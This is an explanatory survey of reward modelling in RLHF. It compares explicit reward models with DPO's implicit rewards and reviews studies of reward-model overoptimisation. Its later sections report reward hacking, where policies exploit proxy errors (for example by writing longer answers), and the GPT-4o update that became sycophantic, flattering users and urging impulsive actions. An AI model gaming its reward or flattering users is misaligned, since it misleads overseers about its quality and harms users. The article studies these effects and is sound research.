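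The written reasons can't account for the whole lead. Wang and colleagues also trained policies on the usual score from a generative reward model, which is the probability it assigns to the policy's answer being better than a reference answer. Those policies scored between 0.6 points below DPO and 2.3 points above it, even though the reward model had learned from the same written reasons. Most of the improvement therefore came from the team's own way of turning the model's judgements into rewards.

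### Tuning, judges and scale

Tuning can change one method's result by more than the difference between methods. Song and colleagues reported a win rate of 44.4% for DPO on the Reddit task with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, while Swamy and colleagues got 54.9% at the same size. A different judge may explain part of the increase, but Swamy and colleagues say they spent a lot of time tuning DPO and that a low learning rate made a large difference. If they had compared their two-stage policy with the weaker DPO result, the gap would have appeared to be 16 points. They also used the settings that suited DPO for the two-stage route, so any remaining bias from tuning probably favours direct training.

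In the *RRC* experiments, the bias may instead favour reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the team saved a copy of the policy every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation prompts, scored by the AlpacaEval 2 procedure. This favours reinforcement learning on that benchmark unless the team selected the direct methods' policies the same way. The extra 7,500 prompts are another advantage unrelated to the quality of the reward model.

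Both teams also used language models to judge open-ended answers. In the main summarisation experiment, the reward model learned from human comparisons and GPT-4o judged the summaries, so the higher win rates don't simply reflect training and testing with the same judge. The reward model and GPT-4o could still share a weakness. For example, GPT-4o's instructions covered completeness as well as accuracy, which may favour fuller summaries whether or not readers want them. Without using GPT-4o, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons while staying near the reference policy. The further round with the reward model improved this measure too, but it shows only fit to old comparisons, and people would have to read the new summaries to confirm that they are better.

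The quality of the reward model can decide which method wins. For Llama, replacing a 3-billion-parameter explicit reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one added about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, which turned a narrow loss to SimPO into a win. A developer choosing between the two methods therefore needs to know how good a reward model they can train on the available rankings, and a published average over other people's reward models is a poor guide to that.

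All the policies in the *RRC* and summarisation comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tasks called for a single reply. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of a reward model to grow on tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations over many turns or work by autonomous agents, but their own experiments only reduced the planning required, by asking for two-word summaries.

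## Why an explicit reward model may generalise better

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), scores any completion. Researchers can therefore train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same ranked pairs, starting from the same language model, and count how often each ranks unseen pairs correctly. This is cleaner than comparing finished policies, since it needs no reinforcement learning and no judge of open-ended text. The explicit model usually ranks unseen answers more accurately, which is puzzling because the two use the same network, loss and dataset and differ only in how they compute the score.

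### The gap in ranking accuracy

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They took three chat models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and trained both kinds of reward on one preference dataset at a time. They tested the rewards on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the three models. Guessing would get 50%.

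| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4) | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

The explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset and more than 90% on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues also ran two tests that each changed one thing. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts and had a different language model write the answers. The implicit reward did worse in both. Across all five settings (the three in the table and these two), the implicit reward's accuracy was lower than the explicit model's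 by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

On unfamiliar data, the accuracy of both kinds of reward fell by more than the gap between them. Explicit reward models trained on Chatbot Arena, for instance, fell from 77.7% to 64.0%. Noisier labels in the other datasets may account for some of the fall, but neither kind does very well on unfamiliar data, even though the explicit model does better.

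The gap nevertheless affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy over two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

The implicit reward did better in some cases. After training on Chatbot Arena, the smallest model's implicit reward correctly ranked 73.6% of the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 62.0% for its explicit counterpart. With the other two training datasets, the explicit model did better on reasoning.

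Results on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), are consistent with the main result. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, ranked 55% of the benchmark's pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size ranked between 62% and 70% correctly. But the models were trained on different data, which could explain the whole difference.

It is less clear whether the gap also exists on familiar data. Swamy and colleagues found one on held-out Reddit summaries. Razin and colleagues found a large one on UltraFeedback, where explicit reward models ranked 75.2% of held-out pairs correctly and implicit rewards 64.6%. In the table above, the difference on that dataset is less than 2 points. Lin's team searched for the best settings for each kind of reward on UltraFeedback, so tuning may partly explain the smaller gap. However, Lin's and Razin's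 teams also used mostly different language models.

### Judging may be simpler than producing

Swamy's team proposed that two-stage training produces better policies because judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. They apply the same idea to ranking accuracy. An implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy.

The difficulty comes from writing one token at a time, since the right probability for an opening depends on how the answer is likely to continue. For the best policy under the penalised objective, the value of an opening is

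q(opening) = β log E[e^(r(x, y)/β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the answer. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a quantity a Q-function, or more loosely a value function. It is also what a critic tries to predict, in a version adjusted for the KL penalty.

Suppose people care only about how an answer ends. A strong ending is worth 2, a weak one is worth 0, and β is 1. The reference policy writes a strong ending 50% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. The values of the two openings are then log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43 and log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49. Compared with the reference policy, the best policy therefore makes the first opening 2.6 times as likely relative to the second, even though nobody cares about openings. An explicit reward model does not need to learn how likely each opening is to lead to a strong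 ending, because it scores finished text, which already includes the ending.

To test whether summaries are easy to judge, Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that a small network is enough to judge a summary, though the test doesn't measure how hard the summary was to write.

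The hypothesis also predicts that a reward model's advantage should vanish where judging an answer is as hard as producing one. The advantage fell to about 1 point with two-word summaries and vanished when summaries were scored by word overlap. A two-word summary is close to a one-token answer, in which nothing follows the token, so its value is just the reward.

Both results fit the prediction, but they concern finished policies, so they don't show whether the implicit reward ranked two-word summaries as accurately as the explicit one did.

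Swamy and colleagues compared how accurately three rewards ranked summaries of ordinary length. The explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward made of the policy's log-probabilities without a reference policy, and then DPO's implicit reward. When they used each reward to pick the best of n new summaries, the results had the same order as n grew. They concluded that better generalisation to new answers cannot be the basic explanation for the explicit model's advantage, because that model was already ahead on data like its training data.

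### An objection from Hamiltonian cycles

Razin and colleagues directly tested one version of this hypothesis, that an implicit reward ranks answers poorly because its network must learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. They chose a task where writing a correct answer is much harder than recognising one. The task involves Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that the graph has an edge for each step, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a route.

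Each prompt described a graph. The preferred answers were orderings of its vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answers were orderings that didn't. The team trained both kinds of reward from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. Yet the policy that defines the implicit reward wrote no correct cycles for any graph, including those it had trained on.

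They also proved that this is possible in general. We can multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about 148 when δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. If the reference policy wrote a correct cycle once in a billion attempts, the new policy would still write one less than once in six million attempts.

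So an implicit reward need not learn to produce good answers in order to rank them. The experiment doesn't touch the claim about finished policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and producing may explain why two-stage training gives better ones. Someone who wanted Hamiltonian cycles would have had no use for the policy in this experiment, however well it ranked them. (Reinforcement learning would also struggle if the policy never happened to write a cycle that could earn a reward.)

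The Q-function argument also partly holds. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but a network might still need many examples to find it. In the experiment, the network may not have needed to plan ahead, because it could rank these answers by giving low probability to any vertex with no edge to the previous one. A task in which early tokens affect the outcome less visibly would be a harder test.

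### Implicit rewards follow the wording

Razin and colleagues instead trace the gap to the way a training step on one answer affects the scores of others. In an explicit reward model, a comparison raises an unseen answer's score if the answer's representation has more in common with the winner's than with the loser's. They derived the matching rule for the implicit reward, again with fixed representations, so that training changes only the output layer that turns a representation into next-token probabilities. For a small step size α, the implicit reward of an unseen answer y′ changes by approximately

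Δr(x′, y′) = α · g · β² · [S(y′, y_w) − S(y′, y_l)], where S(y′, y) = Σ ρ(a, b) · ⟨h_a, h_b⟩

The sum runs over every token a in y′ and every token b in y, and h_a is the representation of the text that comes before a. As before, g is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict. The explicit model's rule has nothing like the coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves:

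ρ(a, b) = 1[a = b] − p_b(a) − p_a(b) + Σ_v p_a(v) · p_b(v)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The function p_a gives the policy's next-token probabilities at a's position, and p_b gives them at b's. If the tokens match, ρ is positive, and similar contexts raise the reward much as they would in an explicit model. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as with synonyms.

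Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word reply and people preferred "Yes" to "No". Let the inner product of the prompt's representation with itself be 1. The changes, in multiples of α · g · β², are as follows.

| Reply | In the ranked pair? | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| No | Rejected | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Sure | No | 0.3 | −0.2 |
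| Never | No | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The step adds 1 to the output layer's raw score for "Yes", subtracts 1 from the score for "No", and leaves the scores for "Sure" and "Never" unchanged. Since the probabilities must still add up to one, every reply then loses 0.2. "Sure" therefore falls along with "Never", although it means the same as "Yes", the reply that people preferred. The output layer can't treat "Sure" and "Never" differently here because it works from a representation of the prompt, formed before the reply. An explicit reward model works from a representation of the prompt and reply together, in which "Sure" probably lies close to "Yes".

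Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this tie between unseen replies. If the representations are fixed and the training answers are one token long, the gap in implicit reward between two tokens absent from those answers never changes. The gap starts at zero because the policy starts out identical to the reference policy, so an implicit reward does no better than chance on such tokens, however long training lasts and however many comparisons it covers. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well arranged. The theorem concerns new answers. For new prompts with the same answers as in training, Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li that an implicit reward can generalise well.

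With longer answers, the effect can be worse than a tie. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, their later tokens appear in different contexts. In contexts like those of the preferred answer, training makes the exact token it used more likely and the alternatives less likely. In contexts like those of the rejected answer, training does the opposite. A paraphrase of the preferred answer has similar contexts but different tokens, so its reward can fall. The reward of a paraphrased rejected answer can rise for the same reason.

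Something like this happened in the experiment with replies that agree or disagree with a statement. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit rewards also ranked all of the original replies correctly, but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs. Accuracy so far below 50% means that training had pushed the paraphrases into the wrong order. The team trained the whole network, so the problem doesn't depend on fixed representations.

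For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for maths. They sorted the tests by whether the wording or the subject had changed. For the chat wording tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

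| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The maths results fit the explanation best. The two kinds of reward were equally accurate on held-out problems, but on maths from another dataset the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance while the explicit reward's stayed near-perfect.

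The chat results fit this explanation less well. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit rewards lost only 4.4, so the gap narrowed. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out chat answers already express familiar content in new words, which would explain why the gap is widest on those answers. That is plausible, but it counts almost any new answer on a familiar subject as a reworded one.

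Reliance on wording also can't explain why the implicit reward did 10 points better on maths and code after training on chat. Razin's team don't explain this result, and it conflicts with the earlier one from Lin and colleagues. Their explicit reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, ranked 83.0% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 71.7% for the implicit reward. Those pairs also cover maths and code, and Razin's team used some of them. Lin's figures are weaker evidence because they come from a single 2-billion-parameter model, but it is still unsettled how a change of subject affects the two kinds of reward.

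An explicit reward model has the advantage on new answers to familiar kinds of prompt, which are most of what a policy generates during reinforcement learning. On a new subject, the advantage may be of little use. The explicit models trained on maths ranked chat and code no better than chance, so a policy trained on their scores there would have learned almost nothing about quality.

Two other differences between explicit and implicit rewards didn't account for the gap. An implicit reward uses the representation at every token, including early ones that don't yet reflect the whole answer, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Razin's team tested these differences by training explicit models on the representations at every token, and implicit rewards without a reference policy. They also tried a third kind of reward model, which prompts the language model to judge whether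 an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It also generalised better to new wording than the implicit reward did, even though it keeps the language model's original output layer. This suggests that the advantage comes from representing the whole answer before scoring it, and that a new output layer isn't essential.

### A simple reward with a complicated value function

Shi and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are needed to learn a Q-function. They assume that people's preferences depend on only a few of the many features in a network's representation. The true reward is then sparse (most of its weights are zero), so a reward model can be learned from fewer comparisons. The value function usually isn't sparse. In the example with two openings, the true reward gave no weight to openings, but their values still differed because the reference policy tended to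 follow them with different endings.

In their theorem, every answer has two tokens, and four quantities matter:

- d is the number of features of the first token.
- k is the number of those features that affect the true reward.
- n is the number of comparisons in the dataset.
- The error is the average squared mistake in the predicted gap between the two answers in a pair.

The analysis gives both methods the correct weights for the second token, so they differ only in what they must learn about the first. Leaving out constant factors, the errors are

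explicit reward model: k log d / n

DPO's implicit reward: d / n

For example, suppose there are 4,096 features, of which 20 matter, and 100,000 comparisons. The natural logarithm of 4,096 is about 8.3, so k log d is about 166. The explicit model's error is then about 0.0017, and the implicit reward's is about 0.041, or 25 times as large. The implicit reward would need about 2.5 million comparisons to match the explicit model's error.

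The advantage shrinks quickly as more features matter. Shi's team cite Yao and others, who found that an effective reward model on fixed representations needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its weights. With 4,096 features, that is 172 to 307 weights, and the ratio of the two errors falls to between 2.9 and 1.6. Above roughly 490 weights, the formula gives the explicit model no advantage at all. (The missing constants could move these figures in either direction.)

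The explicit model reaches the rate of k log d / n only if it is fitted by finding the best set of weights with at most k nonzero, which in general means searching an enormous number of combinations. Penalising the total size of the weights is more practical, but the guaranteed bound on the error then shrinks only as √(k log d / n). In the example, that bound is 0.041, the same as for the implicit reward.

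Shi and colleagues also prove that no fitting method can bring the implicit reward's error below the order of d/n, but the proof requires n to be at least about d², which is nearly 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. At that size, the practical method's guarantee for the explicit model is looser than d/n, so the explicit model is proven to have lower error only when it is fitted with the impractical search. Developers normally use neither method and fit all the weights by gradient descent. Their reward models would benefit only if ordinary training already favours sparse solutions, much as Swamy's team suppose it favours simple ones.

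Razin and colleagues similarly object that the result needs an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method tailored to one particular true reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens, but argue that the value function is the more complicated target at any length. They attribute the difference to the policy's token-by-token structure. If the policy's weights applied to whole answers at once, the reward and the policy would have the same best weights and take equally many comparisons to learn.

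In a small test, Shi's team trained both kinds of reward from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit model outperformed the implicit reward with both sets of labels. That agrees with the theory, but the test didn't vary how many features mattered. An implicit reward that relied on wording would also do worse with fewer examples, because it would have seen fewer words.

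### How to tell the explanations apart

The theorem about sparse rewards can be read as a worked example of the hypothesis that judging is simpler than producing. On both accounts, an implicit reward model has to learn a more complicated function than an explicit one, and enough comparisons would close the gap. The explanation based on wording concerns how training on one answer carries over to others. This can go wrong even when the function is simple, and a network could easily have both problems.

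The existing experiments favour new wording, rather than the difficulty of producing answers, as the explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy. Agreeing with a statement is as easy as recognising agreement, yet the implicit reward fell behind the explicit model on paraphrased replies, putting almost all of them in the wrong order. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is far harder than recognising one, yet the implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit model on that task. The answers consist only of vertex labels, so the test graphs would have introduced few new tokens, if any.

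For finished policies, the explanation that good answers are harder to produce than to judge is still a good one, and the tests with two-word summaries and word overlap support it. Razin and colleagues suggest that relying on wording may also hold back policies trained with DPO. If so, a reward model would help such a policy partly by scoring good answers highly even when they use words that the rankings didn't cover.

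An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by training both kinds of reward on the same pairs, labelled by a known true reward, and varying the length of the answers independently of their wording.

| Condition | If the value function is too hard to learn | If implicit rewards follow wording |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answers, new words in the test | No gap | Large gap |
| Long answers, familiar words in the test | Gap | Little or no gap |
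| Many more comparisons of the same answers | Gap shrinks | Gap on new wording remains |

The theorem about one-token answers settles the first row for fixed representations, in favour of the explanation from wording. The second row would be more informative, particularly on a task where the early tokens determine what can follow and no simple local check exposes a bad answer. If a gap appeared there, researchers could vary only the number of features that affect the true reward. A gap that widened as the reward became sparser would support Shi and colleagues' account.

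## How far a policy can move before predicted values mislead it

All of these accuracy tests use a fixed set of answers, so they can't show how far a policy can move before predicted values mislead it. In theory, this could happen early, late or never, so researchers have tried to measure when it does, mostly by tracking predicted and true value as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows.

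### A reward model in place of people

True value is expensive to track, because people have to judge new completions at many points along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment then had four steps:

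1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of completions and marked the one with the higher score as preferred.
2. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these verdicts.
3. They optimised a policy against a proxy's scores, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, in most cases without a KL penalty.
4. They scored the resulting completions with the gold model.

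A proxy learns from the gold model's rankings without access to its scores, just as an ordinary reward model learns from rankings without access to true value.

As optimisation went on, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If the proxy's errors had been independent normal noise, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because of completions unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

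### Where the curves peak

The team found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

The formulas came from trial and error, not theory. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

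Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

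Gao and colleagues plot their constants without listing them, so the values here are illustrative. In this example, a is 0.8 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning, and b is 0.2 for both. The gold score is in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. The second column gives the number of samples, n, calculated from the KL divergence for best-of-n, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

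| KL divergence | Samples for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.42 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 100 | Out of reach | Not meaningful | 0.39 |

The reinforcement-learning curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at any KL divergence between 9 and 37 would give a gold score within 0.06 of the best. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to b, because b appears in an exponent. A developer who believed b was 0.15 when it was 0.2 would expect the peak at a KL divergence of 106 instead of 20. A policy trained to 106 would have a gold score of 0.34.

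The example also reproduces Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and that it peaks later and somewhat higher. A KL divergence of 10 might therefore be well past the peak for one method and well short of it for another. When the team compared the two methods at the same proxy score, the curves looked much more alike.

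### More comparisons and larger reward models

With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit proxies of every size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Because of the exponential, even a modest fall in b moves the peak a long way out.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

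More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

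Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a scaling law using more recent models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of answers.

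That peak score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern held, with slightly looser fits, when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

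The team also proved an upper limit on the gain from any policy within a KL divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the share of all possible responses relevant to a given prompt. KL divergence or data, whichever is scarcer, sets the limit. If p is 1, increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 4.2 standard deviations to 5.2. The formula also suggests that a hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence.

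The proof assumes that nothing can be predicted about a response that appears in no comparison, which is strange for this subject. Under that assumption, the comparisons help with a new prompt only if a response from the old data also suits it. But in the experiment every prompt was new and the policy wrote fresh answers, so the whole gain came from a kind of generalisation that the proof leaves out. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the formula fits.

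Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy, and best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL divergence of only 8 from that policy. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### What a gold model cannot show

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, even when they are mistaken. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small proxy model picks answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice among 10 answers is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it is a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it is a pothole, which the answer describes as a weakness in the road that lets water in and damages vehicles. The pothole's gold score is 0.55, so the experiment counts it as an improvement on the sponge,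 although most people would disagree.

The gold model and the proxies were also all built on GPT-3 models, so they probably share some errors. Where both overrate the same completions, a policy can exploit the error without lowering its gold score, and overoptimisation looks milder than it would to human judges. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real settings because of such correlations. They also say the curves may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model, which theirs were not. Researchers still evaluate methods with gold models, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

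Two years before Gao's experiment, Stiennon and colleagues had already used human judges to measure one such curve. They varied the KL penalty in PPO to produce summarisation policies at different distances from the reference policy. As the distance grew, the judges found that the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Far enough from the reference policy, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

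This curve shows that the rise and fall isn't just a product of synthetic labels. But it covers only one task and an early version of the team's reward model, so we can't use it to confirm Gao's formulas or predict where the peak would be for another reward model.

### Direct methods overoptimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed margin, while SLiC uses a loss that stops pushing two completions apart once the gap between them is wide enough. The team tried seven strengths of the KL restraint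 for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Weakly constrained policies usually did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. DPO's training loss had little relation to the win rate, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

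Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially Gao's formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL divergence grows, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

The cause is probably different from the one in reinforcement learning. DPO never scores new completions during training, so it can't learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes on them. But its loss leaves the probabilities of completions outside the data largely undetermined, as in Song and colleagues' example with three completions. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models' implicit rewards tracked the length of the answer more closely than larger models' did. Correcting for length during training changed the balance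 between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the decline. Sceptics therefore have a good argument against optimising predicted values too far, but it isn't a reason to prefer DPO, since DPO's performance declines too.

### Other curves from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern of overoptimisation remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, which is too strong if it means that every curve rises and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four shapes that Khalaf and others derived for methods that select among a policy's outputs: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Gui and colleagues also found evidence against a universal rise and fall: most reward models in their tests did no harm when choosing among up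 to 32 answers.

In at least two recent training runs, the policy's performance peaked and then fell as training continued. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy's reward came from rubrics, or lists of written criteria, instead of a learned reward model. The score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the reward kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score ended 22 points below its peak.

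*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's share of correct answers fell from the first measurement onwards during training with GRPO. This share comes from 84 held-out questions, while the KL divergence and proxy reward come from the training batch at each step.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
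| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The sample is small, but accuracy also fell in a larger test of 320 questions, where it was 43 points lower after training than before. The trained model's answers in that test also had more citations and legal jargon. The reported KL figures are far smaller than those in Gao's experiment, but some implementations of GRPO report KL divergence per token. If this one did, the figure for a whole answer would be far larger. Even so, accuracy was already falling when training had barely begun, so a limit on KL divergence borrowed from another project would not have protected against the decline.

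A limit on KL divergence that works for one model can fail for another in the same family. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes Pythia policies trained with an objective that encourages varied output and doesn't tie the policy to a reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely at a KL divergence that the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached without immediate collapse. Training was stable with a KL constraint.

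### When the prompts are new

KL divergence measures how differently two policies answer the same prompts. It doesn't measure whether those prompts resemble the ones whose answers people ranked. On an unfamiliar kind of prompt, a reward model may be wrong from the first update, when the KL divergence is still zero.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade*, from December 2025, shows that this matters in practice. Wang and colleagues reused the reward model's own prompts because of instability and collapses, which they blame on inaccurate reward signals. Leaving maths prompts in lowered the score on AIME25 by 2%, but that is less than one of the test's 30 competition problems, so the collapses are more persuasive evidence.

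The team also trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges open-ended answers. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, whereas answer length was much more stable with the largest. The 72-billion-parameter model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the maths benchmark AIME25, but the choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding performance.

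Larger reward models could also support longer training. In one set-up with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy reached its best pre-collapse version at step 350, or at step 950 with extra stabilising measures. The 72-billion-parameter model didn't need these measures. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, and extend it to a model 24 times the size of Gao's largest proxy. But they don't include a curve of true value against KL divergence, so we can't tell how far the peak moved.

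Even when trained against the largest reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, the two 8-billion-parameter policies lost about 21 points on IFEval, though they gained 18 and 20 points on ArenaHard. IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues say the qualities the model rewards can conflict with strict instructions. A later stage of training, which used automatic checks, more than recovered the loss. Training against the reward model had been stable throughout, so stability alone doesn't show that predicted values are guiding the policy well in every respect.

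### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to reverse the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) reports that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

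OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals and adjusts the weight of each. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to the company's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

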